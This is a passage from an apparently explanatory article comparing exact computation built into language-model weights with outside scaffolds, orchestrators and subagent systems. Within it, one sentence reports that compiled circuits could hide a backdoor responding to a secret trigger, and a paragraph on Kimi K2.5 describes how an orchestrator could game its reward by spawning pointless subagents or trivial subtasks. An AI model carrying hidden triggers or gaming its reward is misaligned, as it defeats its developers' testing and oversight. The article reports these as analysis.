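The next part happens outside the model. A fixed rule called PENCIL looks for text of the form

α CALL β → γ RETURN

and replaces it with α γ. In this example β is Exp2 and γ is foo(Exp1), so the rule erases Exp2 and the markers around it, and keeps the definition. The shortened text becomes the model's next input. The model then opens a new call for Exp1, which turns into bar(obj1). It retrieves the definition of bar, notes that x stands for obj1, looks up x and returns obj1. The rule erases each piece of work as soon as it is finished, and the same process then deals with foo.

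The weights determine every step of the calculation, but a small scaffold still calls the model repeatedly, erases finished work and builds each new input. The model needs this scaffold because its context window holds only 4,096 tokens, and many of the test programs would overflow it if every earlier step were kept. With erasing, the longest input in any test was about 2,200 tokens. The space a program needs then depends on how much information it must keep at one time, not on how long it runs. Compaction in a coding agent serves the same purpose, but a summary can lose something important, whereas PENCIL deletes only text that the rest of the calculation doesn't need.

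Xu and colleagues tested the model on 252 programs they had written. The programs copied or flipped binary digits, added and multiplied, and checked or solved small logic puzzles. The model got every token right across about 225,000 steps. The longest trace had 7,552 lines, roughly 60 times the training limit. It came from multiplying two binary numbers of at most ten digits (below 1,024). Training on short programs was enough because a step late in a long program looks much like a step in a short one.

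A perfect score on 225,000 steps is strong evidence, but not proof. If the steps were independent, it would put the error rate below about one in 75,000 with 95% confidence, and a program with a million steps could still easily fail. Xu and colleagues also show that gaps in the training data can cause errors. One version, trained only on shorter lists of changes, replaced one object's name with another when it copied a list of 52 entries. It got the rest right, and the output looked normal. Another version had never seen a function without arguments, and it got seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps, which ruined the run. The final model's training covered both situations, but the designers had to think of them first.

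A programmer can check the construction of a compiled interpreter once for all inputs, as long as the computer's number format can represent every value precisely enough. The later results on arithmetic circuits show that this condition can also be difficult to meet.

### Arithmetic circuits inside a language model

Percepta's network and the MicroPy model can run programs but can't hold a conversation. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added exact arithmetic to two conversational models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B (about three billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B (about four billion).

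Both models represent each token as a list of 2,560 numbers that each layer updates in turn. Sah lengthened this list by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and calculated weights that connect the new numbers to one another. When the text contains a sum such as "4821 + 377 =", the new weights read the digits, work out the columns and carries, and raise the scores of the correct answer tokens. On other text they add nothing. After a small correction for the longer list, the original weights work almost exactly as before.

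The models rescale the whole list before each layer's calculation, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a circuit designed for an input of 7 might receive 0.07. Sah therefore stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. If the model shrinks both a hundredfold, they become 0.07 and 0.01, and their ratio is still 7. These layers have no division operation, so the circuit recovers the ratio by combining many simple units, each tuned to a different scale.

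On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits were right 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. These scores count only the tokens that the circuit controls, and Granite could still add an unwanted decimal part afterwards. A separate test compared the circuits with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. The models with circuits scored 96.7% and 99.7%, while LoRA training on 12,800 examples reached 42.2% and 61.7%.

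The LoRA result is too weak a benchmark to show that compiling is far better than training. The original Qwen model scored 73.7% on the same test, so this training run made it worse. The result is little evidence of what good training could achieve, especially since the tiny models of Bai and colleagues learned four-digit multiplication almost perfectly with suitable training.

The circuits also handle a narrow range of problems. The main version can add and subtract numbers of up to six digits, but it can only multiply shorter ones, and two four-digit numbers are too long. It does not respond to decimals, parentheses or chains such as 2 + 3 + 4. Sah's compiler can build versions for up to eight digits, and 18 digits would take about 7,000 extra numbers per token, nearly three times the length of the original list. Division needs a separate circuit, which solved all 10,000 test problems with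 32-bit numbers but only 56.1% in the 16-bit format used for the main tests. A program that has to loop an unknown number of times can't fit into a single forward pass.

A circuit's correct answer helps only if the model can read it. An early version of the circuit for Granite wrote one digit per token, but Granite normally receives digits in groups of up to three. Granite's score on 60 school math problems dropped from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct, but the model misread the digits. The score recovered when Sah changed the circuit to write digits in the usual groups.

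### A language model inside a language model

A calculation built directly into the weights runs fast but is inflexible, while a built-in interpreter can run many programs but needs far more tokens. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) measured this trade-off with small language models that write children's stories. An earlier project, QwenPU, had compiled a processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and run a story model on that processor as an ordinary program. Qwen3.5-4B generated about 25,000 tokens for every character of the story.

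Chawla and Dhiman instead trained a story model under strict limits on its arithmetic, so that a compiler could turn it directly into extra layers of a larger model. This combines both approaches, because training found the story model's weights and a compiler built them into the larger one. Each character now takes one token. But the limits made the story model worse at predicting text. It scored 1.145 bits per character, against 0.894 for the model on QwenPU (lower is better). The combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, although the larger model's 0.8 billion weights would normally take up less than two. An outside program still decides when to hand over to the story model. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model can also run on the same computer, may need fewer resources and is easier to update.

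### What an outside interpreter still offers

These results show that exact computation can happen inside the weights. An outside interpreter is still better for most purposes, first because it uses fewer resources. The more efficient form of Sah's circuit increases Granite's memory use from 6.8 to 7.9 gibibytes, and the time to read a 2,048-token prompt from 96 to 130 milliseconds. The extra weights take up that memory even if the user never asks for a sum. In the same study, a simple outside program that detected the sums and sent them to Python got all of them right without adding any weights.

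An outside interpreter can also run almost any program without changes to the model. Percepta's design has much of the same advantage because it takes the program as text, but it needs more tokens the longer the program runs. Putting the program into the weights makes the network larger. *Latest Exact Match Attention* proves that a transformer can run any program for a standard idealized computer, with more weights for a longer program and more tokens for a longer run. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), every line of the program gets its own group of attention heads, so a large software library would need an enormous number of heads.

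Functions built into the weights are also harder to update. If a Python library has a bug, a developer can install a corrected version without touching the model. To fix a compiled circuit, someone has to run the compiler again and distribute new weights to everyone who uses the model. A trained interpreter needs more training and then new tests, because changing the weights could break steps that used to work.

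A built-in interpreter may still be preferable in secure settings where, as Sah points out, running arbitrary code from a model would be dangerous. A circuit that can only do arithmetic can't delete a file. But the same method could hide a harmful circuit that responds only to a secret trigger, and Sah warns that ordinary tests can't reliably find one. An outside interpreter has its own risks, but developers can see when the model calls it and restrict what it can do.

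Tzamos argues that computation inside the model is more transparent because every step appears in the trace. But an ordinary debugger can also record a program's steps, and Sah's circuit computes without writing any out. A better reason for computing inside the model, suggested in the post on austegard.com, is that training might be able to work backward through the whole calculation and improve the model that set it up. This remains speculative. Percepta's heads pick a single entry, and that all-or-nothing choice gives standard training no signal about which other entry would have been better.

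Computing power doesn't give a model access to real files. The MicroPy model can't reach any outside system. Even with an excellent built-in interpreter, a model could test the booking program from the earlier example only after a scaffold copied the program's files into the context window, and the scaffold would still have to save the corrected version to disk.

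## Search procedures: an attempt to train a scaffold into a model

In many problems, unlike long multiplication, the next step isn't always clear, so a solver has to try something, notice that it doesn't work, and go back. Scaffolds often organize this kind of search. A program keeps a list of partial solutions, prompts the model to extend them, and discards the ones that fail a check.

Gai, Block and Risteski tried to train such search procedures into a model's weights. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, from October 2026, they found that students of the same size as the model inside the scaffold didn't catch up with the scaffold. They also proved a theorem that they believe explains why, but it doesn't explain most of the experiments.

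### Brackets, boxes and two ways to search

One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, in which each closing bracket had to match the most recent open one. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The puzzles used a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task also had an unfamiliar version for testing, in which the common kinds of bracket became the rare ones and most Sokoban puzzles needed longer solutions.

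A backtracking scaffold worked on both tasks. After each move the model proposes, a checker estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly. If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold takes the move back with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the estimate doesn't fall, the scaffold almost always keeps the move.

Sokoban also had a scaffold based on A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. The scaffold keeps a queue of positions, scores each by adding the number of moves made so far to the distance from the box to the target, and always continues from the position with the lowest score. The model is used only to narrow the search, because the scaffold adds just the two next moves that the model rates as most likely.

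The model was a two-layer transformer with 0.68 million weights and had first been trained on correct solutions. The team recorded the scaffold's runs as traces, including every move, retraction and score, and trained student models of the same size to write these traces. At test time the students had no scaffold and no checker.

Students that learned only from traces did worse than the original model. Others started from the original model and learned from a mixture of traces and ordinary solutions. They performed about as well as the original model and well below the A* scaffold, which solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

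The team then tried the obvious remedies. Training on 20,000 traces instead of 1,000 barely helped the student, and training for 8,000 rounds instead of 3,000 added only a few points. Adding ordinary solutions helped until they made up about 30% of the mixture, but this only repaired the damage from the traces. Including traces from unfamiliar puzzles slightly raised accuracy on those puzzles. The gap also remained with other random seeds and with each of four versions of the traces.

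The comparison was somewhat unfair to the students that learned backtracking. In some versions, the checker estimated the chance of success by letting the original model finish the puzzle from the current position. Each estimate used one attempt when the team recorded the traces, but 1,000 when they tested the scaffold. So these students imitated a much less reliable scaffold than the one they had to match. This can't explain the failure with A*, which doesn't use that checker.

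### What narrowed the gap

Larger students did better. The team trained students with 0.1 to 11.5 million weights, and the largest overtook the backtracking scaffold on both versions of Sokoban. Every student trailed A*, but the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students got larger.

A simpler scaffold was also easier to learn. In this version of the bracket task, when a checker flags a mistake, the scaffold deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. On familiar strings, the original model got 94.7% right, the best student 97.0%, and the scaffold with a perfect checker 99.6%. On unfamiliar strings, the same student got 67.7%, compared with 65.0% for the original model and 87.3% for the scaffold. Some of the know-how moved into the weights, since the student learned to emit a special token to signal that it should go back, but software outside the model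 still had to delete the four brackets.

The third change was a longer chain of thought, which the team tested on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. A three-layer model learned to write out the first steps of the calculation and then the answer. Its accuracy jumped when it wrote 19 steps instead of 18, and with 19 or more it matched a scaffold that checked every step. But 19 steps is nearly the entire calculation. The scaffold also had a big advantage, because its checker compared each step with the correct solution.

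### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues next tried a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition math problems. The scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempted the whole problem, unlike a subagent in a coding assistant, which gets only part of a task. Each call on the next level read several attempts and wrote a new solution, and this continued up to a single answer at the top. The largest tree had 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

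The model alone solved about 31% of the test problems, and with the largest search tree it solved 43.6%. A student model of the same size, trained to write out the contents of a whole tree as one text, leveled off at about 36%. The student recovered most of the gain from small trees, but larger trees improved only the scaffold's results.

Giving the student a LoRA adapter with more trainable weights (a higher rank) raised its score by only 2.2 points. Training all of the original weights also made little difference. A student based on the version of Qwen with 4 billion weights outscored the scaffold.

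This is weaker evidence about search than it looks, because a model with 4 billion weights is generally better at mathematics and could have beaten the smaller model's scaffold without learning much from the trees. The team had also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so the experiment didn't test whether the small model could have reached 43.6% by using that mode to reason for longer.

Large trees also have a more practical problem: their traces can be too long to fit in the context window, so a student can't learn to write them out. The team ran the same kind of scaffold on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights that specializes in olympiad proofs. Trees with five to seven calls gave no clear improvement over a single attempt. A tree with 40 calls did give one, but its trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the 262,000-token context window.

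### Finding a route one road at a time

The theorem is about a simpler search problem, which is to decide whether a route exists between two points. Take five towns with these one-way roads:

A → B, A → C, C → D, D → E

Suppose we want to know whether we can drive from town A to town E, but the model can only look up whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A program can find the answer by calling the model repeatedly. The program keeps a list of the towns it has reached and uses the model to check for roads from the newest ones to towns that aren't on the list.

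Starting from A, the program uses four calls to check for roads to B, C, D and E, and adds B and C to the list. It then uses four more calls to check for roads from B and C to D and E, and adds D. The ninth call finds the road from D to E, so the answer is yes. If we had started from B, the first four calls would all have returned no and the program would have stopped.

This method is called breadth-first search. With N towns it never asks about the same pair twice, so it needs at most N² calls.

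Without the program, the model has to get from the full table of roads to the answer by itself. Each round of the search depends on the previous one, and a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers. To make this precise, we need three classes of problems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.
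- TC⁰ is the same, except that the circuits can also use gates that check whether most of their inputs are on.
- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with only enough memory for a few positions in the input, if it is allowed to guess and always guesses well.

Looking up one road is in AC⁰. Earlier researchers had shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. Finding a route is in NL, because a machine only has to remember its current town and guess the next road. It is one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that a TC⁰ circuit for finding routes would give TC⁰ circuits for every other problem in NL. So if some problem in NL is outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find routes on every map in one pass.

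The theorem also covers a short chain of thought, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the input has n symbols, the model has k different tokens, and the chain is c·log₂(n + 1) tokens long, the number of possible chains is

k^(c·log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c·log₂ k).

For fixed c and k, this is a power of the input length, so a circuit can check every possible chain at the same time with only a few extra layers. For example, a map of 1,000 towns has a table with a million entries. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and there are only about a million chains of 20 zeros and ones. If the chain were as long as the table, there would be far too many to check.

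### Is the assumption safe?

Nobody seems to have proved that some problem in NL is outside TC⁰, although most complexity theorists believe it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026) still relies on another unproved assumption, that NL is larger than L, to show that finding routes is difficult. L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with the same small memory and no guessing. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on a related conjecture, which it describes as a fundamental open problem and which would imply the one needed here.

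The assumption could be false. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many in the field had relied on. However, L contains TC⁰ and NL contains L, so if the assumption were false, all three classes would be the same, which would be very surprising.

AI systems are now settling questions in this area quickly, and they could settle this one next. The theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October list, include a proof that random numbers don't let a machine with such a small memory solve any more problems, but nothing on NL and TC⁰. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still treated P versus NP as open in December. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the question about NL and TC⁰, because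 both classes lie inside P.

### Many steps against few

Even if the assumption is true, it isn't surprising that the scaffold can do more than the student, because the theorem compares a long computation with a short one. On a map of 1,000 towns, the scaffold can make up to a million calls, while the student gets one pass or perhaps a few dozen tokens.

The model in the theorem also contributes very little, since it only looks up entries in a table, which the program could do itself. The result would also hold for an ordinary program that never called a model. It shows that a loop can do things that a fixed number of layers can't, but not that the loop has to be outside the model.

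A long chain of thought can provide the same loop, because the model can write out the breadth-first search in text, road by road. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including finding routes. A program is therefore not strictly necessary, but it is still the sensible choice because a million lookups would take the model millions of tokens.

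More layers would also help. If a network first finds all routes of up to two roads, it can combine these into routes of up to four, then eight, and so on. Ten doublings are enough for 1,000 towns. The theorem shows that a network with any fixed number of layers will eventually fail as maps get larger, but not at what size a particular model will fail.

There may be a different limit on long chains of thought. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, for example, each extra term changes the answer. But with fixed precision, the numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and the attention on some tokens gets rounded to zero, so beyond some length the model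 can't distinguish all the sums.

Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one earlier token on the model's next output shrinks as the input gets longer. For a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, the effect is at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The model could still give the right answer, but by a smaller and smaller margin.

Qiao and colleagues then add an outside memory, simple tools and a program that calls the model in a loop. They prove that for any computer program, there is such a system that can run it on inputs of any length. This is a better argument for a scaffold than the theorem about routes because it also applies to long chains of thought. But it specifically supports outside memory, since the model never has to read the whole input at once. The limits on a single transformer also depend on the details of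 its design, and the paper cites other constructions in which transformers with fixed precision can run any program. In practice, the size of the context window will usually be a problem long before these limits are.

### What the students lacked

The theorem also doesn't explain the failed students well, because they weren't limited to one pass or a very short chain of thought. The A* students wrote out the whole search and the mathematics students wrote out the entire tree, so they could take about as many steps as the trace contained. The Sokoban grid also had a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit.

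A more likely explanation is that a network with 0.68 million weights couldn't carry out every step of the search reliably. In the scaffold, ordinary code sorts the queue and adds up the scores without mistakes, while the student has to do both itself and also choose good moves. The students that learned backtracking also had to predict the missing checker's output. This explanation fits the finding that larger students did better. It is still a limit on what a model of that size can absorb, but we can't derive it from the theorem.

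The training method may also be to blame. The students learned by imitation, with training making each token of the scaffold's trace more likely. During training they always continued from the scaffold's text, but at test time they had to continue from their own. A student that puts a wrong position into its queue can end up in a situation that no trace contained, where further mistakes are likely.

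Gai and colleagues defend imitation by citing a proof that it works as well as any method when the student is large enough, but they also cite papers showing that it can fail when the student is too small. Since they argue that their own students were too small, imitation may have made the gap larger than it had to be.

Reinforcement learning would let a student practice on its own attempts and find a procedure that suits it, instead of copying the scaffold's. The team didn't test this. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives the idea some theoretical support, provided the model trains on the right data.

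### Removing the working a little at a time

In *Learning through Internalization* (first published June 2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues had more success with simpler tasks and a different method. Their training gradually removes the written working, which had already worked for four-digit multiplication. Their definition of internalization requires the new weights to give the same answers in less time, in a model of the same kind and size.

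The main task was to keep a running total that wraps around at a set number, like the hours on a clock. The model received 15, 20 or 25 numbers and had to give the final total. Networks with four layers learned to do this without writing the intermediate totals. Four layers can't carry out 25 steps one after another, so these networks must have done much of the work in parallel, for example by combining many numbers at once.

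Two other findings support this. Wide networks absorbed the working better than deep ones with the same number of weights. Counters that restart at a prime number were the hardest to learn, perhaps because the network can't split them into smaller counters. For example, a counter that restarts at 12 can be split into one that restarts at 3 and one that restarts at 4, but a counter that restarts at 11 can't be split this way.

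As training removed more of the intermediate steps, the model became less accurate on inputs whose numbers added up to unusual totals. A model can therefore appear to have absorbed a procedure when it has learned a shortcut that works mainly on familiar inputs. Any test of absorption should include unfamiliar inputs, as the tests on brackets and Sokoban did.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that the method works for one task, which is to say whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a row of bits is odd. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to do this with written steps, and still answers correctly after training has removed the steps. Learning the task from questions and answers alone is computationally hard.

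All of these tasks are in TC⁰, so the theorem about routes does not rule them out. They are also much simpler than A* search, which must track many positions at once.

### Practicing with instructions and then without

*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as an agent on tasks that included household chores in the text game ALFWorld and shopping on the simulated website WebShop. For each task, the model first made four attempts without help. It then read the attempts, along with whether each had succeeded, and wrote four candidate "skills", which are short instructions on what to do and how to recover from mistakes.

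The scaffold estimates how useful each skill is by adding it to the prompt and measuring how likely the model's earlier attempts become. A good skill makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model then makes four more attempts, using the best skill only if it passes this test. Training rewards each of the eight attempts that succeeds. After training, the scaffold no longer supplies any skills.

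The trained model succeeded at 94.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 45.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.6% and 36.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On two other tests, it was ahead by about three to four points. A version that was trained to write skills but never used them in its attempts scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, so practicing with the skills accounts for a little under half of the gain on those two tests.

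A model doesn't automatically absorb the instructions it trains with. Evolving-RL, an earlier method, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% without them.

To test absorption more directly, Zhong and colleagues picked training tasks on which the skills had helped early on, and later retested the model on them without the skills. Success without skills rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points, depending on the test. These numbers probably overstate the effect, because the model would have improved on many of its training tasks anyway, and its scores would tend to rise on tasks where it had happened to do badly at first. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on new tasks is more convincing.

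The skills were know-how written as text. Training moved some of it into the weights, but software still has to carry out each action and return the result.

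## Coordinating several model copies

The mathematics scaffold gave many copies of a model the same problem, but AI products more often give each copy a different part of a large task. An orchestrator, which can be a model or an ordinary program, divides the task among these subagents and combines their results. In 2025 Anthropic used mainly prompt instructions to teach a model the orchestrator's job. In early 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that had learned the job in training.

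### What an orchestrator does

Suppose a user wants to compare the public bicycle schemes of five cities. The orchestrator first divides the work, most obviously by giving each subagent one city, and then writes a brief for each. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. When an early version of the system sent out short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025.

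The subagents then work at the same time. In the kind of system that *SwarmBench* (2026) tests, the orchestrator sets each subagent's role, model, tools and starting text during the task. Each subagent sends back a short report. The orchestrator compares the reports, assigns more work if something is missing or contradictory, and then writes the answer.

To compare time and token use, assume that reading a web page takes 10 seconds and adds 4,000 tokens to the context window. A single agent reads 10 pages per city. Each subagent reads 12, because it can't see which general pages the others have already opened. Briefs and reports are 1,000 tokens each, and planning and writing the answer take a minute in total either way.

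| | One agent | Orchestrator with five subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 560 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Total tokens | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Fullest context window | 200,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |

The single agent spends 500 seconds reading (50 × 10), while the subagents all finish after 120 seconds (12 × 10). Each subagent's context window holds 48,000 tokens of web pages plus its brief and its report. The orchestrator's window holds only the five briefs and reports, about 10,000 tokens.

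The totals in the table count each piece of text once per window. But the scaffold resends the whole window at every step, so the single agent processes 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 5.1 million tokens. The five subagents process about 1.6 million because their windows stay short. Providers usually charge much less for text they have already processed, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. Subagents can cost more or less than a single agent, depending on the pricing and how much work they duplicate.

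### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model has about a trillion weights. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the system of orchestrator and subagents an "agent swarm". Besides the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that assigns it a task. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator gets a single message back.

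Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning but froze the weights of the subagents, which were copies of the model from earlier in its training. It did this because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent made the mistake. Four subagents may have done good work while the fifth failed, or all five may have done well on badly chosen subtasks. If training adjusted every copy according to the final result, it would often reward bad work and penalize good work. With the subagents frozen, the orchestrator can treat their reports like search engine results, and training only has to improve how it uses them. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

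*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys systems that instead freeze the main model and train the subagents around it. For example, a search subagent gets a reward if the main model can answer correctly from the documents the subagent found.

The reward for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator had three parts:

reward = λ₁ · (starting subagents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

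The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which discourages it from doing everything itself. Early in training it delegates badly, so working alone gets better results, and it might never practice delegating enough to improve. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "serial collapse". But this reward is easy to exploit, since the orchestrator can start dozens of subagents with pointless assignments. The second part therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could still collect this reward by handing out trivial subtasks, which is probably one reason Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counted by the end of training.

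Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, which it measured in "critical steps". At each stage of a task, this measure counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the subagent that takes longest:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + largest number of steps by any subagent in stage t)

In the bicycle example, the orchestrator takes one step to start the subagents, each subagent takes 12, and the orchestrator takes one more to write the answer, which makes 14 critical steps out of 62 in total. If the orchestrator gave three of the cities to one subagent, that subagent would have to read more than 30 pages, and the number of critical steps would more than double. The limit therefore rewards an even division of work. But it doesn't penalize the total number of tokens, so a split that saves a little time by using many more tokens still scores well.

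The training tasks included searching many independent sources and analyzing long documents. These tasks were hard to finish within the limit by working one step at a time, but the prompts contained no instructions to split them up. As training went on, the orchestrator ran more subagents in parallel and its accuracy rose.

### What the swarm gained

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. This gap overstates the benefit of having several copies, because the single agent had no way to free up space in its context window and any task that overflowed the window counted as a failure. When the scaffold discarded the history each time the window got too full, the single agent reached 74.9%, which is most of the gain without any subagents. The remaining 3.5 points are not very certain, since the BrowseComp scores come from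 one run each.

The swarm also did better on WideSearch, where the answers are long lists of facts, scoring 79.0% against 72.7%. It scored 58.3% against 41.6% on Moonshot's own test, but Moonshot designed that test around very large tasks that suit a swarm.

The time savings are clearer. The single agent took three times as long as the swarm to reach a score of 30% on WideSearch, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. According to a post on the Kimi website, the swarm cut total running time by 80% in internal tests.

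These comparisons set a swarm against a single agent, so they don't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra copies. A better test would give the same subagents to the model before and after it learned to orchestrate. The rise in accuracy during training suggests that the later version would do better, but doesn't show by how much.

Some of the know-how also remained outside the weights. In one demonstration, the system analyzed 24 hours of computer game footage split into 32 files, and the orchestrator started one subagent for each file. Its chain of thought mentions a project file that instructed it to use parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more. The decision to delegate therefore came partly from this file, though the model still had to write the briefs and assemble the results into a web page.

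Moonshot has since expanded the system from up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in Kimi K2.5 to up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in its successor, K2.6, according to the May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. OpenAI's Codex also runs several coding agents in parallel. But Kimi K2.5 was the only commercial system in the survey whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Other companies may do the same without publishing it.

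### Coordination by prompt

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system whose developers had to write down how its agents would coordinate because they couldn't rely on a model's training for this. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. At the end, a separate agent matched the claims in the report to their sources.

Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic fixed this with rules in the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Moonshot's training was meant to teach the model to make this decision from experience. A rule in a prompt is quicker to write and easier to change, but it can't cover every kind of task.

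The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. For example, it found every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

Much of the improvement in accuracy probably came from using more tokens. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Using several context windows is a practical way to apply more tokens to a question than one window can hold, but a fair test of coordination would let the single agent use as many tokens.

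Anthropic also warned that the method was poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. It said this described most coding tasks at the time. The lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish and couldn't correct one that had gone in the wrong direction.

### A model that calls itself from code

An orchestrator that writes every brief in full can't easily manage thousands of subtasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead let the model write a program that calls other copies. The scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a Python environment and shows the model only the input's length and a short excerpt. The model then writes code that splits the text into pieces, calls another copy of the model on each piece and stores the answers. A three-line loop can start a thousand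 calls. At greater recursion depths, the copies can write such programs too.

One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for every pair of list entries that meets some condition. The list is about 32,000 tokens long, but a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.1% when it read the list directly. With the code environment but no calls to other copies, it scored 43.9%. Calls to copies of the smaller GPT-5-mini raised this to 58.0%, and a recursion depth of three raised it to 76.0%.

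The copies helped much less on questions about 1,000 documents, which contained 6 to 11 million tokens and could not fit into GPT-5's context window. The code environment alone brought the score to 88.0%, and calls to other copies added about three points. Much of the apparent benefit of subagents can come from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code.

Recursion can also hurt performance if the model doesn't know how to use it. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights, dropped from 48.0% to 26.0% on a test of sorting and counting entries when the recursion depth increased from one to two. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model often made errors in its code, and so did the copies it called. On a test of long chains of reasoning, the recursive scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems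 fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to break up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The hints came with no extra resources, so the model evidently lacked some of the know-how.

A model can learn to coordinate copies of itself with fairly little training. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 successful runs in which Qwen3-Coder wrote the programs, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Qwen3-8B's scores in the recursive scaffold rose by a median of 28% across four tests, although the training tasks came from a different set. It also finished more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. As at Moonshot, the training concentrated on the copy that delegates. Zhang and colleagues reason that a copy given a well-chosen piece of text needs only general reasoning skills, which the model already has.

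The recursive scaffold made its calls one after another, so it lacked the swarm's speed advantage. Zhang and colleagues expect parallel calls to make it considerably faster.

### When more copies make the results worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind an orchestrator directed the other agents, in another the agents debated as equals, and a third combined the two. In the fourth, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers at the end. The study tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total token budget for reasoning.

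On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One subagent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations.

On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, while a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task. Working in parallel didn't help because each step in crafting depends on the one before.

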